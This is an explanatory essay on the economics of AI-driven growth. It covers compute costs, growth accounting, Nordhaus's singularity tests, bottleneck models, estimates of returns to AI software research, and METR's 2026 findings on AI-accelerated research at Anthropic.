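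Analysts already expect a slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest data-centre companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion until 2030. On that path, this spending would never reach 1% of world output. These forecasts may well be too low, given how fast spending has risen. But if the boom lasts into the 2030s at close to its present rate, the world economy will have to grow much faster than it does now.

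Suppose instead that growth in spending on AI chips slows to 3% a year after inflation, in line with the world economy. The effect on progress depends on whether cost falls with time or with experience. The table applies the transistor equation to AI chips, assuming that spending doesn't depend on price.

| What makes AI chips cheaper | Gain in performance per dollar, spending up 68% a year | Eventual gain, spending up 3% a year |
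|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 49% | 49% |
| Time and experience equally | 49% | 30% |
| Experience alone | 49% | 2% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the split for AI chips. The wartime evidence points towards the middle row, and the lack of any clear acceleration since 2023 points a little towards the top one. If either is right, computing would keep getting cheaper much faster than almost anything else people buy. But even if chip improvement depended on time alone, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each year would grow by about 53% a year instead of 150%, because buyers would no longer be increasing their spending so quickly.

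## Whether faster computing speeds up GDP

Computing has improved by nearly 50% a year since the 1940s, but growth in the wider economy has hardly changed. Output per hour in American business has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. Anyone who expects cheap computing to transform the economy has to explain why it hasn't already.

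### A fast-growing input with a small weight

Economists use growth accounting to divide an economy's growth among its inputs. Each input contributes its share of total costs multiplied by its growth rate. If computing makes up 3% of costs and firms use 30% more of it each year, it adds 0.9 percentage points to growth. Labour, at 60% of costs, would add 0.6 points if it grew by only 1%.

If computing's share and growth rate stay the same, computing adds the same 0.9 points to GDP growth every year. GDP then grows faster than it would without computers, but its growth doesn't accelerate. With a constant share of 3%, a millionfold increase in computing multiplies output by 1,000,000^0.03, or about 1.5. At 49% a year, that increase takes about 35 years, so it adds about 1.2% a year to output.

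This gain is much smaller than the millionfold improvement in computing because the extra calculations are worth much less than the early ones. If statisticians valued them all at the original price, an economy that began with 3% of its output in computing would appear to have grown 30,000-fold. Nobody would have bought that many calculations at the original price, so statisticians keep updating the prices they use.

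Official US figures are similar. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), software and information-processing equipment account for about 1.1 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in business capital in 2024. Capital makes up roughly 40% of costs, so software and this equipment contributed a little under half a point of the 3% growth in output.

### What happens to the weight

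As computing gets cheaper, its share of costs can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing can replace other inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, firms use so much more computing that its share rises. If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls, because a faster computer is of little use without more of the people and materials that go with it.

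When the elasticity σ is constant, the formula for computing's share s is:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) · R^((σ−1)/σ)

Here s₀ is the starting share, and R is the factor by which computing has grown relative to the other inputs. In the table, s₀ is 5% and computing grows 30% a year faster than the other inputs, compounded continuously, so R is about 400 after twenty years.

| Elasticity | Share after 20 years | Share after 40 years | Points added to growth: start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
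|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 15% | 37% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 11 |

Computing improves equally fast in all three rows, which differ only in the elasticity. After forty years, computing adds almost nothing to growth if the elasticity is slightly below 1, but has produced the fastest boom in history if it is slightly above 1.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of income in American business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now, although a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing grew 20% to 30% a year faster than other inputs over those 25 years, the formula gives an elasticity of about 0.93 to 0.95. Because this is already close to 1, a modest change in what computers can do might push it above 1.

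### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, asked what an approaching singularity would look like in economic statistics. He first circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in 2017, and published it in a journal in 2021. He counts growth of more than 20% a year as an economic singularity.

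In his model, output Y depends on labour L and capital K, and technology A makes capital more productive:

Y = F(A · K, L)

With α as capital's share of income and g for growth rates, output grows at:

g_Y = α · (g_A + g_K) + (1 − α) · g_L

Nordhaus treats all capital as information capital and assumes that people invest a fixed fraction of output in more of it. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, α falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1, and the economy comes to consist of information capital producing more information capital.

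In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, A grows 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth stays modest for decades, passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%, and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the pace of innovation never changes. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential. This is an economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense but not a mathematical one, because output never reaches infinity.

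Wages also rise in this example, growing 200% a year by year 80, while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This wage growth depends on workers remaining somewhat different from machines. If a machine can do everything that a group of workers does, their pay falls with the price of the machine. Around 1900, for example, mechanical calculators replaced the "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once.

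### The tests, then and now

Nordhaus tested this model on American data up to about 2015. The table lists his findings alongside newer figures where they exist. The wage test comes from the 2015 version, as summarised in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Sign of an economic singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | Estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 |
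| Accelerating total factor productivity | No: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s | 1.0% a year in 2019–25, 0.8% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by almost half a point a year since 2000 | 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No, slightly slower | 0.1% a year slower in 2019–25 |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Yes, but slowly | About half of all growth in capital, 2019–24 |
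| Accelerating wages | No, slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted combination of labour and capital, so it measures growth from better methods rather than more inputs. To test for errors in the statistics, Nordhaus also checked whether it was accelerating outside the computer industry, and found that it wasn't. In the 2017 version, he counted four of his six tests as negative or ambiguous and two as weakly positive. Extrapolating those two put the singularity a century or more away, and he concluded that it "is not near".

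The newer figures mostly support him. Total factor productivity growth has recovered from 0.6% a year in 2007–19, but only to about its average since 1987. Labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest for six years. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the rise over the full year was 2.4%.

The elasticity estimates in the table, which Jones and Tonetti cite, make this test look more clearly negative than it did to Nordhaus. But they cover all kinds of capital, most of which couldn't do mental work, so they are weak evidence about machines that can do a lawyer's or an engineer's job.

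Capital's share of income is the best evidence on the other side. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital's, and by that measure capital's share has reached a record high. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive under half of national income in 2026, for the first time since at least 1929. But if capital's share in business keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus estimated for the whole economy, it won't reach 80% until the 2090s, about when he expected.

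The cause of the rise also matters. Information technology's share of income has fallen since 2000, so growth in that share can't be the direct cause. Over the past year, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. High profits can come from market power or scarce products as well as from machines that replace workers, and Nordhaus's test can't distinguish between these causes.

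Software passes its test more convincingly. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that software investment grew 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, the fastest of any type of asset, but that information-processing equipment added less to capital growth in 2024 than in 2019. These detailed figures stop at 2024, so they miss most of the recent surge in AI data centre spending.

Contributors to the forum discussion thought the tests were useful, but objected that Nordhaus relied on a few decades of data and a very particular model. The model is also weak because it assumes a constant elasticity. If AI suddenly became able to do most jobs, the elasticity would jump, and decades of slowly changing shares would not have predicted the jump. The tests can therefore detect a gradual approach to an economic singularity but can't rule out an abrupt one.

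### Bottlenecks

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why rapid progress in one industry may do little for the whole economy. A string quartet needs as many musicians today as it did in Mozart's time. Musicians' pay must still rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the industry that isn't improving.

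Suppose an economy spends half its income on goods whose productivity grows 10% a year and half on services whose productivity never grows. Overall growth starts at 5%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the goods' share of spending falls to 12% after forty years, and overall growth falls to 1.2%, even though productivity in the goods industry still grows 10% a year.

Nordhaus looked for this effect in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, as Baumol expected, but this reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services were a partial exception, since their share rose as their prices fell.

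In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI by dividing production into tasks. As machines take over more tasks, those that remain can limit output however productive the machines become. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated every task in producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at lightning speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. To see how much weak links matter, suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of:

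(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to all the mental work that people could do from a computer, which they put at a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
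| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely productive mental work would raise output by just under a fifth.

That seems too low as a forecast, because the formula assumes nothing else changes. Millions of displaced office workers would presumably find other work, some of them in the jobs that had become bottlenecks. The formula also limits the size of the gain, not its speed. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, enough to more than double America's recent rate.

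Even automating nearly everything doesn't remove the limit. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would make output 3.6 times as large, after which growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%. Nordhaus uses an aircraft's crew to show how much the last few tasks matter. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

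Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole economy, including the effect of automation on research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

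These figures are from a March 2026 draft, and the results have changed between versions. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early for the same reason as Roodman's.

The historical part of their work rests on weaker evidence. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks had been automated in each decade, and from its answers they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

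Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's case convincing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Both could be right about how bottlenecks work, because their forecasts differ mainly over how soon machines will be able to do jobs like caring for a confused patient or rewiring an old house. We can't infer that timing from the price of a calculation.

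### What GDP misses

Growth may already have accelerated without showing up in the statistics. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody had a good way to measure.

GDP misses some of the benefits of computing. Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting price rises from growth in spending. If a phone costs the same as last year's but takes much better photographs, its price has in effect fallen, and statisticians who overlook this will underestimate growth. They also underestimate growth when they add new products to the price index after their steepest price falls. A free map or search engine adds nothing to consumer spending, however useful people find it.

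Nordhaus tried to estimate the size of these errors. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was as good as a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Counting the extra photographs people took, he estimated the unmeasured benefit at around $25 billion a year, or about 10% of what American consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. He also cites an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that adding mobile phones to the price index late understated growth in telecommunications by about 2 percentage points a year. Correcting an error of that size would add only 0.05 percentage points to growth in total consumption, because telecommunications is a small part of it.

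For an upper limit, Nordhaus supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in all the information technology that consumers buy by 10 points a year. Those purchases are about 2.5% of GDP, so overall growth would be 0.25 points too low. (He writes 0.025%, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

He sets aside the 77% of information technology that businesses buy. If the statistics understate how good airlines' computers are, airlines will produce more than expected from their measured inputs, and their total factor productivity will rise. Between 1987 and 2014, total factor productivity grew exceptionally fast only in the computer and electronics industry, at 8% a year, and there was no general acceleration elsewhere.

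This reasoning works for services that a business uses up in production, such as data processing, but less well for servers that it buys as an investment, because GDP counts these as final output. If statisticians miss improvements in the servers, they underestimate GDP too, so 0.25 points isn't a true upper limit.

Broader estimates of the error are larger. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a group of economists advising the US Senate, concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. But the error hides an acceleration in growth only if the error itself increases. If statisticians missed one point of growth in 1996 and miss one point now, the official figures still show correctly how much growth has changed.

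Free AI services probably make the error somewhat larger. Suppose a billion people each got $500 a year of unmeasured value from them. That would be $500 billion, or about 0.4% of world output. If it had built up over four years, it would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Even ten times that value would have added about one point a year.

Mismeasurement could plausibly hide a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%, but not an economic singularity that raised it from 2% to 20%. American business output grew 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If it were really growing 20% a year, output after five years would be more than twice what the statistics showed, and people would surely notice.

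### What a forecaster can infer from flat growth

Flat GDP growth is strong evidence that no economic singularity has begun, but much weaker evidence against a technological one, because machines could surpass people at intellectual work well before the economy reorganises to use them.

Personal computers had been common for years before productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. According to an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, much of that revival came from retailers using computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. The article cites a study in which executives spent only about an hour and a half a week using AI, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in productivity. More capable AI might spread faster, since it could do some of the reorganising itself, but new factories and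 power stations would still take time to build.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a technological singularity has begun. She puts the probability of flat GDP growth in the first few years at 80% if it has begun and 95% if it hasn't. Seeing flat growth should then lower her estimate only to about 46%. If growth were still flat twenty years later, she should lower it much further, because such a long lag would be hard to explain.

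Computing's share of income would probably give an earlier signal than GDP. If that share began to rise steadily while computing kept getting cheaper, the elasticity would probably have moved above 1, and further improvements would add more and more to growth. Spending on AI chips is already rising by about 68% a year, even as performance per dollar improves by 49%. But investors are paying for those chips, and computing's share of income will rise only if customers pay enough for what the chips produce.

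## Whether AI researchers can replace population growth

If AI could do research, the world could again turn extra output into extra inventors, as it did before the demographic transition. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would need only chips and electricity, and would get cheaper as chips and software improved.

In Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson describes the old feedback loop with AI systems in place of a growing population. More ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and more AI systems produce more ideas, so the loop doesn't depend on birth rates.

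### When the loop accelerates

The semi-endogenous growth equation gives the condition for this loop to speed up:

A′/A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and research effort S grows in proportion to technology A. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research. Writing S = c · A gives:

A′/A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers must more than offset ideas getting harder to find. The table shows how long repeated doublings of technology take when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

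| Doublings of A | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

With β at 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the model has a mathematical singularity. With β at 1.2, each takes 15% longer, but AI researchers would still make an enormous difference, because the same twenty doublings would take about 13 million years with a fixed number of researchers.

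Kurzweil's simplest equation, in which knowledge improves computers and computers add to knowledge, matches the middle column. AI that designed computers would make his description literally true, but there is no particular reason for λ and β to be equal. Davidson notes that growth models often need an exact coincidence of this kind, which economists call a knife-edge condition, to produce steady exponential growth.

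Some models of self-improving AI avoid the problem by assuming that β is zero. In Kendiukhov (2020), *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, human engineers double the performance of computers every 18 months. When machines become as intelligent as people, they take over the engineering, and the growth rate then rises in proportion to their intelligence. If people start out 100 times more intelligent than machines, machines catch up in about ten years, and their intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. But the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law is evidence against a β of zero.

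### Software that improves software

AI could speed up research through two feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software, which then does more research on the same chips. This could happen inside a few companies without visibly changing GDP. The wider loop needs the rest of the economy, because higher output has to pay for more chips, power stations and robots.

Researchers call a self-sustaining acceleration of the software loop a software intelligence explosion. To judge whether one is possible, they estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles once. This number, r, equals λ/β when S is proportional to A, so the loop accelerates if r is above 1. The formula for steady growth, g_A = λ · g_S / β, gives a way to estimate it from past data:

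r = λ/β = g_A/g_S

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The most relevant measures how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, and implies a 3.2-fold gain each year. The other three concern the computation needed to train a model.

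In Tadepalli's model, more efficient software increases the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, much as population growth increased the number of human researchers. If chip performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, the amount of AI research that a fixed budget buys, on tasks AI can already do, grows about 3.7-fold each year, while the human population grows by less than 1%.

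Other estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what would follow. Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for different kinds of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli collects the published figures:

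| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

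The lowest estimate comes from chess, which may have the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that frequent measurements of software progress are rare in most fields. Ho and Whitfill found a good chance that r is above 1, but they warn that their measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. As with chips, counting only the companies' own staff may exaggerate the growth of research effort, which would make the true r higher than these estimates.

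An r just above 1 would produce a surprisingly slow explosion. If λ is 1 and AI takes over research while software is improving 2.5-fold a year, the mathematical singularity is about 17 years away with an r of 1.07 and 2.2 years away with an r of 2. The initial pace matters as much as r does, because an eightfold speed-up when AI takes over would cut the 17 years to about two.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that fully automating AI research would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It gives a probability of about 60% that progress then keeps accelerating. It concludes that overall AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but not thirty times without a radically new kind of AI. Forethought says the exact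 numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", which seems right, since they combine several guesses.

### Work that only people can do

Until AI can do every part of research, the remaining human work limits how fast the software loop can run. If AI can do a share a of research tasks, and each of those tasks becomes practically free, the most that research effort can rise is a factor of:

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

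Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula gives larger gains from automation than the one Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy, because researchers whose old tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of research AI can do | Limit with σ = 0.3 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 134,000 times |

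The limit is proportional to the number of human researchers, so population still matters, but automation can easily outweigh a fall in that number. With σ at 0.61, a 0.4% fall in the share of work that only people can do offsets a 1% fall in the number of researchers. Even slow automation could therefore prevent the stagnation that Jones expects from a shrinking population.

Tadepalli shows that the loop can keep accelerating only if the human-only share also shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it is shrinking, Tadepalli uses time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60% of the remaining work, weighted by hours, within a model's reach. After removing the part of this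 progress that came from bigger computers, Tadepalli finds that automation is more than three times as fast as the condition requires, although the margin of error includes rates too slow to meet it.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli points out that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which inputs count as plausible. The runs are more useful for finding which inputs matter most. No run in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of runs in the fastest fifth.

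Measuring a task's difficulty only by its length probably makes automation look easier than it is. An AI system may be able to write code for a day but still be unable to choose a good research question for an afternoon's work.

### Experiments also need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips that could be used for something else. Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and for training new models, so its 49% figure doesn't account for the possibility that these shortages would stop the loop.

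Such shortages could change the answer. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Some of the software progress credited to additional staff must therefore have come from additional experiments. As a rough illustration, suppose staff and computing each account for half of research effort, and computing for research grew as fast as the world's total. With chips fixed, the software loop's r would then be about 0.45 instead of 1.07, and progress would slow.

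This illustration assumes an elasticity of 1 between computing and researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got two very different answers. In their baseline model, researchers can substitute for computing quite easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading AI models, the elasticity was about zero, so more researchers would not help without more chips.

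If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is below 1, there is a limit to how much even an unlimited number of AI researchers could increase research effort. When computing makes up half the cost of research, the limit is a 16-fold increase with an elasticity of 0.8 and a twofold increase with an elasticity of 0.5. Once effort stops growing, exponential progress ends, as it would with a fixed human population. A 16-fold increase could still compress many years of research into one.

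Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and a good researcher learns more from each one. But if each new generation of models needs larger experiments, this reduction may not be enough. Small experiments can answer only some questions, so the true elasticity probably lies between the two estimates. That range is too wide to say whether a software explosion is possible on today's chips.

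### Chips, power stations and robots

The wider loop is less sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find, because it can add hardware as well as improve software. In Kremer's farming economy, population was proportional to A^k, where k is 1 divided by the share of output that goes to land. Almost the same algebra applies when machines replace people, but k is then 1 divided by the share that goes to all inputs that nobody can manufacture. Growth accelerates when λk is greater than β.

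At present, the main input that nobody can manufacture is human labour, which earns about 60% of income. That makes k about 1.7, too low to overcome a β of 3 for the whole economy even if machines did all the research. If robots and AI systems could do all human work, the remaining inputs that nobody can manufacture would be land, minerals and other natural resources. If these earned 10% of income, k would be 10 and the loop would accelerate easily, but if they earned a third, k would be 3, which is just at the threshold for acceleration.

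Research also has physical inputs such as laboratories and instruments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes them in the equation for technology, with C for thinking and P for physical work and equipment:

A′/A = α · (C^γ · P^(1−γ))^λ · A^(−β)

It sets γ at 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in US data. A thousandfold increase in thinking alone would then raise research effort only about 126-fold. If C grew in proportion to A while P stayed fixed, acceleration would require 0.7λ to exceed β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress will also cause an industrial explosion, in which case P would grow too. But drug trials and factory construction would still take time, however many AI systems planned them.

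Epoch AI's GATE model covers the wider loop, combining AI automation with economic growth. According to Tadepalli, it uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, with 0.83 as the top of its range. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. This difference can lead to very different economic forecasts even if both sides agree on what AI will be able to do. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise 3.6-fold with Jones and Tonetti's figure but more than a hundredfold with GATE's 0.61.

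### Growth above 30% a year

In his report, Davidson examines how likely the wider loop is to produce explosive growth by 2100. He defines explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, GWP would double about every two years and eight months.

In Open Philanthropy's report, Davidson gives two arguments for taking explosive growth seriously besides the restored loop from ideas to output. The first is that standard growth models, including those built to explain the steady growth of the last century, usually predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour very easily. The second relies on history rather than theory. Economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred years to reach 3%. Davidson thinks that 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is too little evidence to rule out another rise.

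One objection he discusses is that 30% growth would be unprecedented, but so was 3% growth before the industrial revolution. Another is that the models that predict explosive growth also predict infinite output, which is a reason to distrust their predictions for the final years more than the acceleration before them.

Another objection was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. This was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, because spending on AI chips has grown by about 68% a year. But a fast-growing industry can remain a small part of the economy. Computing's share of income, for example, has fallen since 2000.

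The remaining objections on his list are harder to answer. Returns to research could diminish too quickly for explosive growth, or people might remain essential for some tasks. Better AI can remove the second obstacle but not necessarily the first, and the case for explosive growth depends on overcoming both.

Most economists would have given explosive growth very little chance. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that GDP per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey included growth rates for the twentieth century but no mention of the earlier acceleration or advanced AI. It's weak evidence about explosive growth, because the experts weren't asked to consider that possibility.

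Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible, because the same theory predicts a slowdown if population growth keeps falling and AI can't replace human researchers.

### The evidence of November 2026

A feedback loop should become visible before AI does all the research. Kendiukhov notes that growth could start to accelerate while people and machines are still working together.

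METR looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work.

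The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to that October (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

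METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times using the estimate for all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A similar acceleration has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the pace of progress to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. At that time, AI systems could do little research by themselves. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a jump in Anthropic's scores between February and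 April 2026 that the company credited to its human researchers. A good new training method can therefore closely resemble a feedback loop for a year or two.

Time horizons have grown very fast since 2023, but their growth has not clearly accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that METR's time horizons now double about every 110 days. This is within the margin of error of METR's earlier estimate for the period since 2023, which was 131 days with a range of 107 to 161. Even at a constant pace, time horizons would grow tenfold each year. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

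The same tests suggest that people are still needed for tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI well on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is worthwhile. If this kind of judgement stays difficult for AI, it could become the bottleneck for the loop.

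*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

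In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks progress has now passed it. Anthropic's announcement is a forecast, so it adds little evidence about current models, but it does show that people with access to the internal data expect the acceleration to continue.

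Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence doesn't yet show whether it will compound. With r at 1.07 and AI doing all the research, a year of software progress at the recent pace would speed up further progress by only about 6%. A near-doubling in a year is much more likely to come from AI taking over human work, together with new training methods and more chips. Speed-ups from taking over human work end when none is left, and whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on r.

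The findings are therefore good evidence that AI can substitute for some human research and that research effort can grow much faster than population, but weak evidence that λ exceeds β. Testing that would require separating the gains due to AI from those due to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on chips. Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.
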